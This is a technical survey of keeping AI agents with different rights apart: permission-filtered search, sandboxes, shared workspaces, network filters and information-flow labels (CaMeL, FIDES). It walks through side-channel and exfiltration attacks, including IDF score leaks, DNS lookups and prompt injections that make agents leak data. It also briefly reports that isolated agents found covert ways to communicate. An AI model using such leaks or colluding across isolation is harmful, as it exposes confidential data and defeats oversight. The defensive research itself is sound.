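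Zhong and colleagues compared the layouts in PostgreSQL, using 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. The baseline searched one shared index and then filtered the rows. They tuned each method to find 95 percent of the nearest permitted passages.

HoneyBee did best with roles arranged like a company hierarchy, where each role inherits the documents of the roles above it. For searches that returned ten passages, it was 6 times as fast as row filtering and used 1.4 times the memory. Building one index per role was only slightly faster and used 3.5 times the memory. For searches that returned 100 passages, HoneyBee was up to 13.5 times as fast as row filtering and used 1.24 times the memory. The gain was probably larger because row filtering needs a much longer candidate list to find 100 permitted passages.

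With randomly assigned permissions, HoneyBee used 1.9 times the memory and was only 1.3 times as fast, because the roles had no natural groups to split along. In another test, where users held up to nine roles each and could read more of the collection, row filtering was about as fast as one index per role and used a fraction of the memory. An index for every combination of roles was the fastest layout in that test, but took up to 408 times the memory of a shared index. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) likewise notes that a single index with filtering afterwards is more efficient when a client may read a large part of the collection. HoneyBee was tested only with synthetic permissions, so a company would have to test its own before expecting these speeds.

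HoneyBee partitions data to save time and memory, not for secrecy. Several roles can share a partition, and the database still filters the results after searching it. The mail agent's role could therefore share a partition with Birch's documents unless the company gave that role its own.

### What hidden passages do to the results

Filtering removes hidden passages from the reply but leaves them in the index, so they still take up places in the candidate list. Suppose the database collects exactly 100 candidates, drops the hidden ones and returns at most ten of the rest. The mail agent gets ten passages when it searches for "login problems" but only two when it searches for "buying a competitor", so the other 98 candidates in the second search were hidden. Without reading any of them, the agent now has good reason to think the company is discussing an acquisition.

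The database could keep searching until it has ten permitted passages. The agent would then learn nothing from the number of results, but the search would take longer whenever many hidden passages were close to the query.

In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) measured a timing leak of this kind in PostgreSQL's row filtering. Leakproof conditions, such as equality tests, can run before the policy check. If one of them finds a hidden row through an index, PostgreSQL still has to check the policy on that row, so the query takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. Espiritu and Cash used the halving method that found Dale's fee to recover 99.99 percent of the million social security numbers in a test table. The attack took two and a half hours in total, with about 40 queries per number.

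Two changes closed the leak for a policy that restricts each user to one site. The researchers sorted the index by site first and rewrote the policy so that the database could use that order. A search then covered only the user's own part of the index, and the attacker's accuracy in guessing whether a value existed fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent, which is chance. With either change alone, it stayed at 100 percent. The fix in effect partitions the index, and it works only for policies simple enough to express as a sort order.

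Espiritu and Cash attacked row filtering and keyword search, not vector search, so the size of any timing leak in a filtered vector index is still unknown. An HNSW search also takes a different path for every query, which adds noise to the timing. But a database that filters after the vector search uses the same order of operations as the systems they attacked, so a company should not assume there is no leak.

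### Finding a hidden word from a score

Keyword search has a leak that needs no timing. Search engines rank a document higher if it contains a query word often, and give more weight to rare words. A word's rarity is its inverse document frequency, which in its simplest form is

idf = ln(*N* / *df*)

where *N* is the number of documents in the index and *df* is the number that contain the word. If the engine computes both numbers over the whole index, the score of a permitted document depends on hidden ones.

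Suppose the company's search engine also indexes issues, so the mail agent can add text by filing one. An outsider wants to know whether the company has dealings with a firm called Dale. The agent files an Alder issue containing "Dale" and a random string, "qvzkrmwt", and searches for each. The index now holds 1,000 documents. The random string occurs only in the agent's issue, so its inverse document frequency is ln(1000/1) = 6.91. If "Dale" also gets 6.91, no other document mentions it. If one hidden Birch contract mentions it, "Dale" gets ln(1000/2) = 6.21. Both searches then still return only the agent's own issue, but the score is lower for "Dale".

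The gap between the two values is ln(1 + *h*), where *h* is the number of hidden documents containing the word. This doesn't depend on the size of the index, so the agent doesn't need to know how many documents there are. A gap of 0.69 means one hidden document contains the word, and 1.61 means four do.

Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, now ranks with a formula called BM25, for which Espiritu and Cash give the inverse document frequency as

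idf = ln(1 + (*N* − *df* + 0.5) / (*df* + 0.5))

With 1,000 documents, BM25's inverse document frequency is 6.50 for a word in one document and 5.99 for a word in two, so the same test works. BM25 also uses the average length of all documents, which hidden documents affect too.

### The attack on GitHub

Büttcher and Clarke described this leak in 2005 for search on a single computer. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, showed that it could be exploited on large commercial services. They first confirmed it in their own installations of Elasticsearch and MySQL and in five hosted search products. PostgreSQL and four other systems did not show the leak, apparently because they kept a separate index for each customer. The researchers then attacked three live services: the code-hosting site GitHub, the database service Orchestrate.io, and Xen.do,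 which searched a user's accounts on other services such as Gmail and Dropbox. They played both attacker and victim and searched for random strings to avoid spying on anyone.

A large service spreads its documents over many shards, which are separate indexes with their own word counts. An attacker's document reveals only what is on its own shard, and the service does not show which shard that is. To test whether two of their own documents were on the same shard, Wang and colleagues put the same random string in both and checked whether its score dropped below that of a string in only one of them. They kept creating documents and discarding those that landed on a shard they already had, and after 104 hours with one account they had one document on each of 191 GitHub shards.

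Scores on GitHub changed slightly as other users added files, but a second document containing the same string lowered the score by more, from 9.04 to 8.84. The attack correctly classified every word in 50 trials, each with 50 words planted in the victim's file and 50 that were not. It could also estimate how many documents contained a word, with an average error below 0.5 percent for counts up to 999.

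The attack works badly for short words, because other people's documents usually contain them too. Random strings of four or five characters were almost always on the shard already, while strings of nine or more were there less than 0.5 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number would still have up to a million possibilities to try. Wang and colleagues wrote that one account could try them all on one shard in under a day, but at GitHub's limit of 5,000 searches an hour, with one guess per search, it would take a little over eight days.

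On some systems, an attacker can recover a hidden word one letter at a time instead of guessing it whole. Espiritu and Cash used a feature of Elasticsearch and its offshoot OpenSearch to test whether any hidden document contained a word beginning with given letters. The feature completes partly typed words, and its scores also depend on hidden documents. A random password of twelve lowercase letters has about 95 million billion possible values, but finding it one letter at a time takes at most 26 × 12 = 312 tests. In some configurations, they could also recover short sequences of text and piece together approximate sentences. Their attack, like the earlier one, requires permission to add documents, so an agent that can search but not write is much less dangerous.

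### Removing hidden documents from the ranking

Xen.do responded to the findings by removing scores from its replies. This makes the attack harder but does not stop it, because the order of the results can reveal the same information. The mail agent could file two issues that are identical except that one contains "Dale" and the other a random string, then search for both words at once. If neither word occurs anywhere else, the issues tie, and the engine breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as age. If a hidden document contains "Dale", the issue with the random string comes first. Wang and colleagues used this attack successfully on GitHub's web page, which shows no scores. The attack failed on Orchestrate.io, which gave words different weights depending on their order in the query.

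Separate indexes remove the leak completely. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, which suggested separate indexes for small deployments but said they could cost too much for large ones. Elastic also suggested turning off ranking or keeping sensitive words in fields that do not affect it. Another approach keeps one index but recalculates the word counts for each user from the documents that user may read, which takes extra storage and computation.

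Wang and colleagues preferred to take the word counts from public documents only. A word that no public document contains gets a count of one, however many private documents use it. They tested this on a standard collection of about 530,000 documents with 150 queries, using word counts from Enron's published emails. With the BM25 ranking formula, the share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 44 to 43 percent, and with an older formula it stayed at 43 percent. Searches took about 1 percent longer. The test covered only English prose, so it is unclear how well public counts would rank source code. Espiritu and Cash found no evidence that GitHub had changed its system in response to the 2017 attack.

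For the company, a separate Alder index is simpler than any of these. It uses 4 percent more memory and gives the mail agent word counts, average lengths and candidate lists that contain nothing from Birch.

### Vector scores and hybrid search

A vector search engine usually scores a passage by the angle between its vector *d* and the query's vector *q*:

score = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

This formula does not count other documents, so if the embedding model stays the same, adding a Birch contract does not change the score of any Alder passage. The test with "Dale" therefore fails. As described above, hidden passages can still affect which permitted passages the search finds, but not how it scores them.

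Many products offer hybrid search, which combines vector scores with keyword scores because embedding models are poor at exact names and product codes. If the keyword half uses BM25 over the whole index, its word counts include hidden documents, and its scores leak information about them. Combining the two ranked lists can add another leak. A common method gives each passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for being in place *r* on each list. Suppose an Alder passage is the best permitted match on one of the lists. It earns 1/61 = 0.0164 points from that list if no hidden passages rank above it, and 1/64 = 0.0156 if three do. An agent that sees these points can work out exactly how many hidden passages rank above the Alder passage. The engine should therefore filter each list before it assigns places, and take its word counts from the agent's own view.

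*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes newer schemes that build the access policy into the vectors. One kind applies the same secret rotation to all vectors under the same policy. This preserves the angles between them, so an Alder query still finds Alder passages, but its angle to a Birch passage becomes more or less random. A forbidden match is therefore unlikely but still possible. Anyone who obtains the stored vectors can also compare their angles to tell which of Alder's passages resemble each other.

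### Permissions that change after indexing

A search index contains copies of the documents, and usually of their permissions, and both can be out of date. Suppose a design note belongs to Alder until noon, when a manager moves it to Birch. If the index copies permissions only at midnight, the mail agent can retrieve the note for another twelve hours. Wang and colleagues found that GitHub usually indexed a changed document within a minute, while Xen.do took 20 to 30 minutes. They measured changes to text, but a permission stored in the same index could easily lag as long.

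The company can reduce the risk by checking permissions twice. The database uses its own copy of the permissions to find ten candidates, and the search tool then checks with the document store whether the agent may read each of them now. This catches the design note and takes ten quick lookups. A document that has just become available to the agent will be missing from the results until the database's copy is next updated, which is inconvenient but leaks nothing. The tool should also compare version numbers, because if someone deletes a confidential paragraph from a document that the agent may read, the old passage would still pass a check on permissions alone.

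Partitioning makes access harder to withdraw, because a document may have copies in several partitions and the database has to update all of them. In HoneyBee, removing a user changes only the table that directs searches, but removing a document from a role means changing the role's partition. Zhong and colleagues found that small updates worked as well as a rebuild for the first few new roles, but after about five, searches became slower than with freshly built partitions.

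Even a deleted document can keep affecting scores. Search engines like Elasticsearch mark documents as deleted and remove them later, and Wang and colleagues observed that word counts apparently fell only after the removal. If the company deleted its only contract with Dale, the mail agent might still detect the name for some time.

### Summaries and memories

Many agents also save notes for later tasks, which developers call the agent's memory. These notes often go into their own vector index, which the agent searches as it searches documents. Suppose the mail agent reads the design note in the morning and saves "Alder's login change will ship in May". At noon the design note moves to Birch. The document search now hides it, but the agent's memory still returns the saved sentence. Searching the memory for text from the design note would not find that sentence, because the agent wrote it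 in its own words.

The same thing can happen between agents. If they share a memory, the internal assistant may save a summary of a Birch meeting there, and the mail agent can retrieve it without accessing a Birch document. Giving each agent its own memory prevents this, but it doesn't help when a document's permissions change later.

To handle those, the memory has to record which documents each note came from. Before returning a note, the search tool checks that the agent may still read every one of them:

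readers(note) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

A note based on other notes must also list their original sources, or the restriction is lost after one round of summarising. The list should include everything the agent had in its context when it wrote the note, since nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced the wording.

This rule hides a lot. If the mail agent has a summary of nine public manuals and the design note, it loses access to the whole summary as soon as the note moves to Birch, even if only one sentence came from the note. The company can have a trusted program write a new summary from the nine manuals. For old notes with no recorded sources, the company can only delete everything the agent saved after first reading the design note, assuming the logs show when that was. If the agent has already emailed a customer about May, none of these steps recalls the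 email.

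## Separate workspaces, machines and network access

So far the mail agent has acted only through tools that other people wrote, but many agents also write and run their own programs. Suppose customers attach crash logs to their emails, and the company lets the mail agent analyse them with short Python scripts. A script can open files, start other programs and connect to other machines without calling a tool through the gateway. If the internal assistant's scripts run on the same server under the same account, the mail agent's scripts can read the assistant's files.

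Checking the text of each command does not reliably prevent this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77, the rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell commands. In 52, a filter on command text failed, for example because it blocked one way of deleting a file and the agent used another. The operating system handles every attempt to delete a file, whichever program makes it, so the company should enforce the restriction in the operating system or in a layer below it.

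### Namespaces and system-call filters

The kernel is the central part of an operating system. It controls files, memory, running programs and network connections, and programs ask it for these through system calls, such as a request to open a file. On Linux, namespaces give a group of programs its own version of what the kernel shows:

- **Files.** A mount namespace determines which folders the programs can see. The mail agent's could contain Python, its libraries and one folder of crash logs. The assistant's folder would have no path there at all.
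- **Processes.** A process namespace hides other running programs, so the mail agent cannot list the assistant's programs or stop them.
- **Network.** A network namespace has its own connections. The company can give the mail agent none, or just one that leads to a proxy.

A container is a group of programs in namespaces like these, usually started from a packaged set of files called an image. All containers on a machine still send their system calls to the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let one container reach the others.

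A system-call filter reduces this risk by making the kernel refuse calls that the agent's programs do not need. Linux filters can compare simple numbers but cannot read text in a program's memory, such as a file path. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to enforce fixed rules about folders and ports inside the kernel. A separate supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which address it is trying to contact. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so that the program cannot substitute a forbidden address after the check.

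Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, while a Docker container takes roughly 300. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. But Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and side channels from their threat model. No filter helps when the flaw is in a system call the agent is allowed to make.

### User-space kernels and small virtual machines

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the machine's own. This second kernel is an ordinary program. It handles most of the agent's system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection and 20 to 40 percent to reading files in sequence. The same agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from a language model, so they were hardly any slower overall.

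A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate, and a program called the virtual machine monitor connects the virtual machine to the host, the physical computer it runs on. According to *SideKernel* (2026), an attacker must break out through this monitor to reach the host. Firecracker, a monitor Amazon uses for its cloud functions, emulates only a few devices to keep the boundary between the virtual machine and the host small.

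These categories only partly predict how much of the operating system a sandboxed program can reach. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products with their default settings and counted how many of 14 operating-system features that past attacks had relied on were reachable from inside each sandbox. The count was 5 for the gVisor product, 7 for a Firecracker product, 11 for a standard container, and 11 and 12 for two other microVM products. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a virtual machine it may belong to the agent's own kernel rather than the host's. The study excluded hardware side channels and attacks between tenants, so its counts concern escape to the host, not whether two neighbouring agents can learn about each other.

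| Mechanism | What the agent has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Its view of files, processes and network | The whole kernel, the hardware |
| Namespaces and a call filter | The same view | The kernel functions behind allowed calls, the hardware |
| User-space kernel | A second kernel that handles most calls | The host kernel through fewer calls, the hardware |
| MicroVM | A full kernel and separate memory | The host beneath the monitor, the hardware |

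The shared hardware includes processor caches, which can leak information even when no agent escapes. With every mechanism in the table, two agents also share any storage and network services that the company connects to both.

### A private layer over common files

Copy-on-write lets agents work from the same files without seeing each other's changes, and it avoids the time and space that a full copy for each agent would take. Suppose the company keeps its log-analysis scripts in a 2-gigabyte folder that both agents may read and change. Both start from the same read-only base, and each has a private layer for its own changes. If the mail agent edits a 10-kilobyte script, its layer holds only that script, and the assistant still sees the original.

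In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), Wang and Zheng describe a file system of this kind called BranchFS. When an agent opens a file, BranchFS looks first in the agent's own layer, then in the layers of any ancestor branches, and finally in the base. The first time the agent changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the agent's layer. If the agent deletes a file, the layer stores a marker so that the base version doesn't reappear. Creating a branch takes less than 0.35 milliseconds, however large the base is.

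The layers keep changes separate but do not hide them. All BranchFS branches appear as folders under one location, so an agent that can see that location can open another agent's branch. To prevent this, the company has to put each agent in a mount namespace that contains only its own branch.

The same technique works for memory. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended gVisor so that an agent can clone a running session, including its programs, files and internal network connections. In a test with chip-design software, cloning took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and sessions running side by side used 31 to 72 percent less memory. Cloning suits a single agent trying several approaches at once, but it is riskier between agents with different rights, because a clone inherits everything in memory. If the company created the mail agent's session by cloning the assistant's,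 the new session would include any Birch records the assistant had loaded.

A private layer also lets someone review changes before they take effect. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after their study, holds every change until the user accepts it and lets the agent inspect and undo its own steps. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. Later review cannot undo a leak, however, and leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the harm in the reports.

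### Merging changes back

At some point the company will want the mail agent's improved script in the common folder. To handle such updates, BranchFS freezes the base while branches exist. The first branch to finish replaces the base, and all the other branches become invalid. This works when the branches are rival attempts at one task, because only one result is needed. It would work poorly for two agents with different jobs, since one of them would lose its work.

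A three-way merge can keep the work of both. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives every agent a private workspace and saves the state of the original folder as a baseline. When the agent is done, the system compares the baseline, the agent's version and the current version. For a script with three settings, the comparison might look like this:

| Setting | Baseline | Agent's version | Current version | Result |
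|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Retries | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Detail | Low | High | Medium | Conflict |

The merge keeps the agent's change to the timeout and someone else's change to the retries, because only one of them changed each setting. Both changed the level of detail, so a person or another rule has to resolve that conflict.

*KISS Sorcar* (2026) does something similar with Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code. It copies the user's unfinished edits into the agent's workspace so that the agent works from the same files, and later merges only the agent's own changes. A lock prevents two merges from running at once. But if Git doesn't track the folder, the agent works on the user's files directly. This keeps the agent running, but a company that relies on the separation should refuse to start the agent in that case.

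Some changes make sense only together, such as a new table and the report that reads it. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has data-processing jobs write to a temporary branch and publish all their results in one final merge, so other clients see either all of the new tables or none.

Merging also lets information pass between the two agents. If the mail agent is notified of a conflict in the detail setting, it learns that somebody else has edited the same line. BranchFS likewise returns an error to the losing branches, so the agents working in them can tell that another branch has finished. The company can prevent both leaks by having a trusted program do the merge and telling the mail agent only that its changes have arrived.

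Some files can also affect programs outside the sandbox after a merge. Many coding agents read settings files that list commands to run at startup, and these commands often run without any restrictions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking agents from changing such files at all, even inside their own workspaces and even if a user would approve. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the mail agent write a command that the internal assistant later runs with full access.

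### Filtering outbound traffic

The mail agent's scripts may need some network access, for example to download a list of known error codes. The company can block every connection from the agent's network namespace except one to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards a request only if its destination is on an approved list.

A list of allowed hosts is often too coarse. If the company permits a file-storage service, the agent can upload data to an outsider's account on it as well as to the company's. Rules about the method and path of each web request are more precise. Sandlock, for instance, can let a program download from one path and refuse all uploads. But most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can apply such rules only if it decrypts the traffic first. The agent's programs must then accept certificates that the proxy issues, which lets the proxy read everything they send,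 including passwords.

Looking up a domain name is also a form of network access. Before a machine can contact a named site, it asks a name server for the site's address, and that server may pass the query to one that the site's owner controls. In March 2026, security researchers reported that a tool for running agents' code in Amazon's Bedrock service still resolved domain names in its "Sandbox" mode, which was supposed to restrict outside connections. Data could therefore leave through these lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that Amazon called this the intended behaviour and changed its documentation to state that the mode allows name resolution.

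NVIDIA recommends restricting agents to designated name servers. This prevents agents from leaking data through name lookups only if those servers refuse to look up names outside the permitted list, because a server that forwards every query also forwards any data the agent has put in it. Sandlock looks up the permitted names once, before the agent's program starts, and uses the same addresses until the program ends, so the program doesn't need to query a name server.

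### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July 2026, Red Hat published a test of these measures, separately and together. The company ran the same coding agent in three set-ups. The first used a small virtual machine with no filter on outbound traffic. The second used an ordinary container with OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA that restricts file access and system calls and sends network traffic through a proxy. The third ran OpenShell inside the virtual machine.

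Red Hat then tried two attacks on each. In one, a program in the sandbox read the agent's environment variables, which included access keys, and sent them to an unapproved address. The testers ran this program themselves, assuming that a prompt injection would eventually get a model to do it. The other used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to alter a file shared with other containers on the machine.

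| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out access keys | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering another container's file | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The virtual machine had no rule about destinations, so it treated the stolen keys like any other traffic. OpenShell relied on the kernel to enforce its rules, so it could not protect against a flaw in the kernel. Red Hat started a new container from the same image and found the altered file there, which confirmed that the damage had spread.

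The result is convincing but narrow. Red Hat, which sells the virtual-machine product, chose one attack aimed at each layer's known weakness, so the test does not show how often either layer would fail in practice. It also did not combine the attacks. In the third set-up, OpenShell ran inside the virtual machine with the agent. If its proxy was there too, an agent that found a flaw in the virtual machine's own kernel might disable the proxy and then send the keys out. Such an attack would not reach a proxy on a separate machine. Keeping the keys out of the agent's container, as Agyn does, would have left less to steal.

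### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

A company that rents its machines may not want to trust the cloud provider either. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the provider cannot read it. However, giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine takes a lot of time and server capacity. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that each one takes about 18 seconds to start, and that a server with AMD's version of the technology can hold only about 500.

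The Omega system runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted, and isolates them from each other there. It uses three of the processor's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and sets the permissions of the other two. The middle level runs the platform that starts agents, checks their tool calls against a policy and keeps a log. The agents run at the lowest level, each with its own memory, and have no direct access to the network or storage. The language model runs on a graphics processor that also encrypts its memory.

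| Omega compared with | Start-up | Memory | Time per agent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 3.3 times as long | 1.54 GiB more in total | 36% more |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 65 times faster | 5.7 times less | 7% more |
| One confidential machine per agent | 181 times faster | 10.6 times less | 5 to 20% less |

The containers and ordinary virtual machines in this comparison ran the model without encryption, which made them faster. Omega passes messages between two agents through shared memory, so they took a third to a seventh of the time that messages between separate machines did.

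Bodea and colleagues ran the performance tests without the separation by privilege level, an important part of the design that they had not yet built. They timed a single switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03 percent to a task's running time. That estimate is plausible, but it doesn't show how secure the separation would be. Omega also doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels or denial of service.

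Side channels matter more here than with separate machines because the agents share more resources. One scheduler divides processor time among them, and one model service batches their requests together. An agent might therefore notice when others are busy by timing the replies it receives.

### Permitted services as a path between agents

Suppose the company now runs each of its agents in a separate virtual machine, with a proxy that permits only a few internal services. Both agents use one of these services to translate customers' emails, and it keeps a glossary to which clients can add terms. If an injected instruction makes the internal assistant add the name of a Birch customer to the glossary, the mail agent can read it there. The proxy forwards both agents' requests because the service is permitted, and both virtual machines are still working correctly.

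Even without a glossary, the two agents could still affect each other through a shared quota. If the service tells every client how many of the company's hourly requests are left, that number leaks information just as the tracker's shared issue counter does.

Data can also leak through storage that outlives a task. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested two commercial agent products in 2025. In one, files from a user's session stayed in the container's storage, where a later user could find them. In the other, a container working on one code repository could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session.

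According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep isolated during tests in July 2026 found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure without an outsider's help.

### Listing what two agents can both affect

These cases have a common form. Let *E*(*A*) be everything that agent *A* can affect, directly or through other programs, and *O*(*B*) everything that agent *B* can observe. *A* can send information to *B* only if the two sets overlap:

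*E*(*A*) ∩ *O*(*B*) ≠ ∅

The company should therefore list every service that one agent can affect and the other can affect or observe. It can then remove each service, duplicate it or make it read-only. Removing a service takes it out of both sets. Duplicating it gives each agent its own copy, so *A* affects one copy and *B* observes the other. Making it read-only takes it out of *E*(*A*), though *B* can still observe it.

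| Shared item | How an agent can affect it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Files left from earlier sessions | Saves a file | Remove: delete the sandbox after each session |
| Translation service | Adds terms, uses up the quota | Duplicate: one service and quota per agent |
| Python libraries | Edits or replaces them | Make read-only |

The list has to include what lies behind each service, because two translation servers that use the same database would still share a glossary. "Read-only" also has to cover more than files. A service that only answers queries may count requests, cache recent answers or slow down under load, and each of these lets one client affect what another observes. The kernel and the hardware belong on the list too. Giving each agent its own virtual machine duplicates most of the kernel, but the agents still share hardware unless they run on separate computers.

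For some entries the company will reject all three changes. A second copy of the language model might need several more graphics processors, so both agents will probably keep using one model server. The company then has to find out how much information leaks through it. The issue tracker must also stay shared, because the assistant's job includes reading the Alder issues that the mail agent files. An outsider's instructions can reach the assistant through those issues, so the assistant's rights may have to change once it has read one.

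## Restricting an agent by what it has already read

A fixed view gives the internal assistant the same rights throughout a task, whatever it has read. Suppose an employee asks it to help Alder's outside partners with a login bug. The assistant reads in a Birch issue that the Birch team fixed the same bug for a customer called Dale, then files an Alder issue that explains the fix and mentions Dale. The gateway allows both calls because the assistant may read and write in every project. The partners can now see a confidential customer's name.

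Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include permission to send it. The company cannot enforce this limit by forbidding either call, since the assistant needs both for ordinary work. Muruaga's gateway could forbid the combination, but it records only the types of action taken within one session. Information-flow labels attach the restriction to the data instead. A label records who may receive a piece of data, and the system copies the label to everything derived from that data.

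### How labels combine

In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data may move only to places whose label is equally or more restrictive. If *y* is derived from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and ⊔ stands for the join, then

label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ)

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use two kinds of label to apply this to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those on every list, as with an agent's saved notes. If Bea and Ben may read the Birch issue, and Ada, Bea and Pat, an outside partner, may read Alder's issues, only Bea may read text based on both. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and one untrusted source makes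 the result untrusted.

A language model's output may depend on anything in its context. The simplest design therefore gives the whole conversation one label, and every call the model writes inherits it. Before each call, ordinary code checks two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as filing an issue, only if the label is "trusted".
- The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who can read it there is on the data's list of readers.

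In the example with Dale, the labels change like this:

| Step | Who may read the conversation | Integrity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee makes the request | Everyone | Trusted | |
| Assistant reads the Birch issue | Bea, Ben | Trusted | Allowed |
| Assistant files an Alder issue, visible to Ada, Bea and Pat | Bea, Ben | Trusted | Refused |

The assistant could still send its explanation to Bea. If it had also read an issue that the mail agent filed for an outsider, the conversation would be untrusted, and the first rule would stop the assistant from filing anything.

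Each rule gives less protection alone. With only the second, an injected instruction could make the assistant file nonsense, but could not make it send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. With only the first, data can reach the wrong people, but only when nothing untrusted has influenced the assistant. The first rule would allow the assistant's mention of Dale, which was a mistake, although Costa and colleagues assume that such releases are intentional.

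### CaMeL: planning before reading

If the whole conversation carries one label, a single outside email can stop the assistant from acting for the rest of the task. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls the Dual LLM pattern, a remedy he proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text or the quarantined model's answers, which it handles only by name.

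The pattern still lets an attacker change those answers. If the quarantined model looks for Bob's address in some meeting notes, a line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send Bob's document there. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes this by tracking where each value came from. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the release notes to the customer who wrote about the login bug:

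1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_email("login bug")
address = ask_reader("Find the address", email)
notes = get_document("release notes")
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the lines one at a time. It marks *email* as untrusted because an outsider wrote it.
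3. The quarantined model finds the address. The interpreter marks *address* as untrusted too, since it came from *email*.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for *send_email*. If the address is on the company's list of known customers, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the employee.

An instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program was written before any model read the email. The instruction can still change the address, so the last check is necessary. Because the privileged model never receives the emails, the company could use a cloud model for planning and a smaller model on its own machines to read the emails.

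If the program has branches, untrusted data can influence which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows this for agents that operate a screen, where a fake button can lead the agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan.

### FIDES: hiding results from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result. It hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. When the assistant fetches an outsider's email, FIDES might show the model the date but replace the body with a name such as *#email_0.body*. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES inserts the text just before the call runs. The conversation stays trusted while the argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted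 message body.

Sometimes the model can't choose the next step without information from the text. It can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted, or ask an isolated model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and records this restriction in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries three. The company might let the assistant act on a single bit from an untrusted email, since one bit can't hold an instruction. The answer can still be false, though, and many answers together can carry more information. Sixty yes-or-no answers about a Birch record could carry the twelve-letter customer name from the issue-counter example.

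### Results on AgentDojo

The version of AgentDojo that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, and each test run hides one attack in the data for one task. With GPT-4o they measured the share of tasks completed without an attack, and separately counted the attacks that succeeded:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
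| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three for FIDES with checks. Label checks lowered the ordinary agent's score by an average of 42 percentage points across the four groups of tasks, and hiding results recovered 8 of those points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables.

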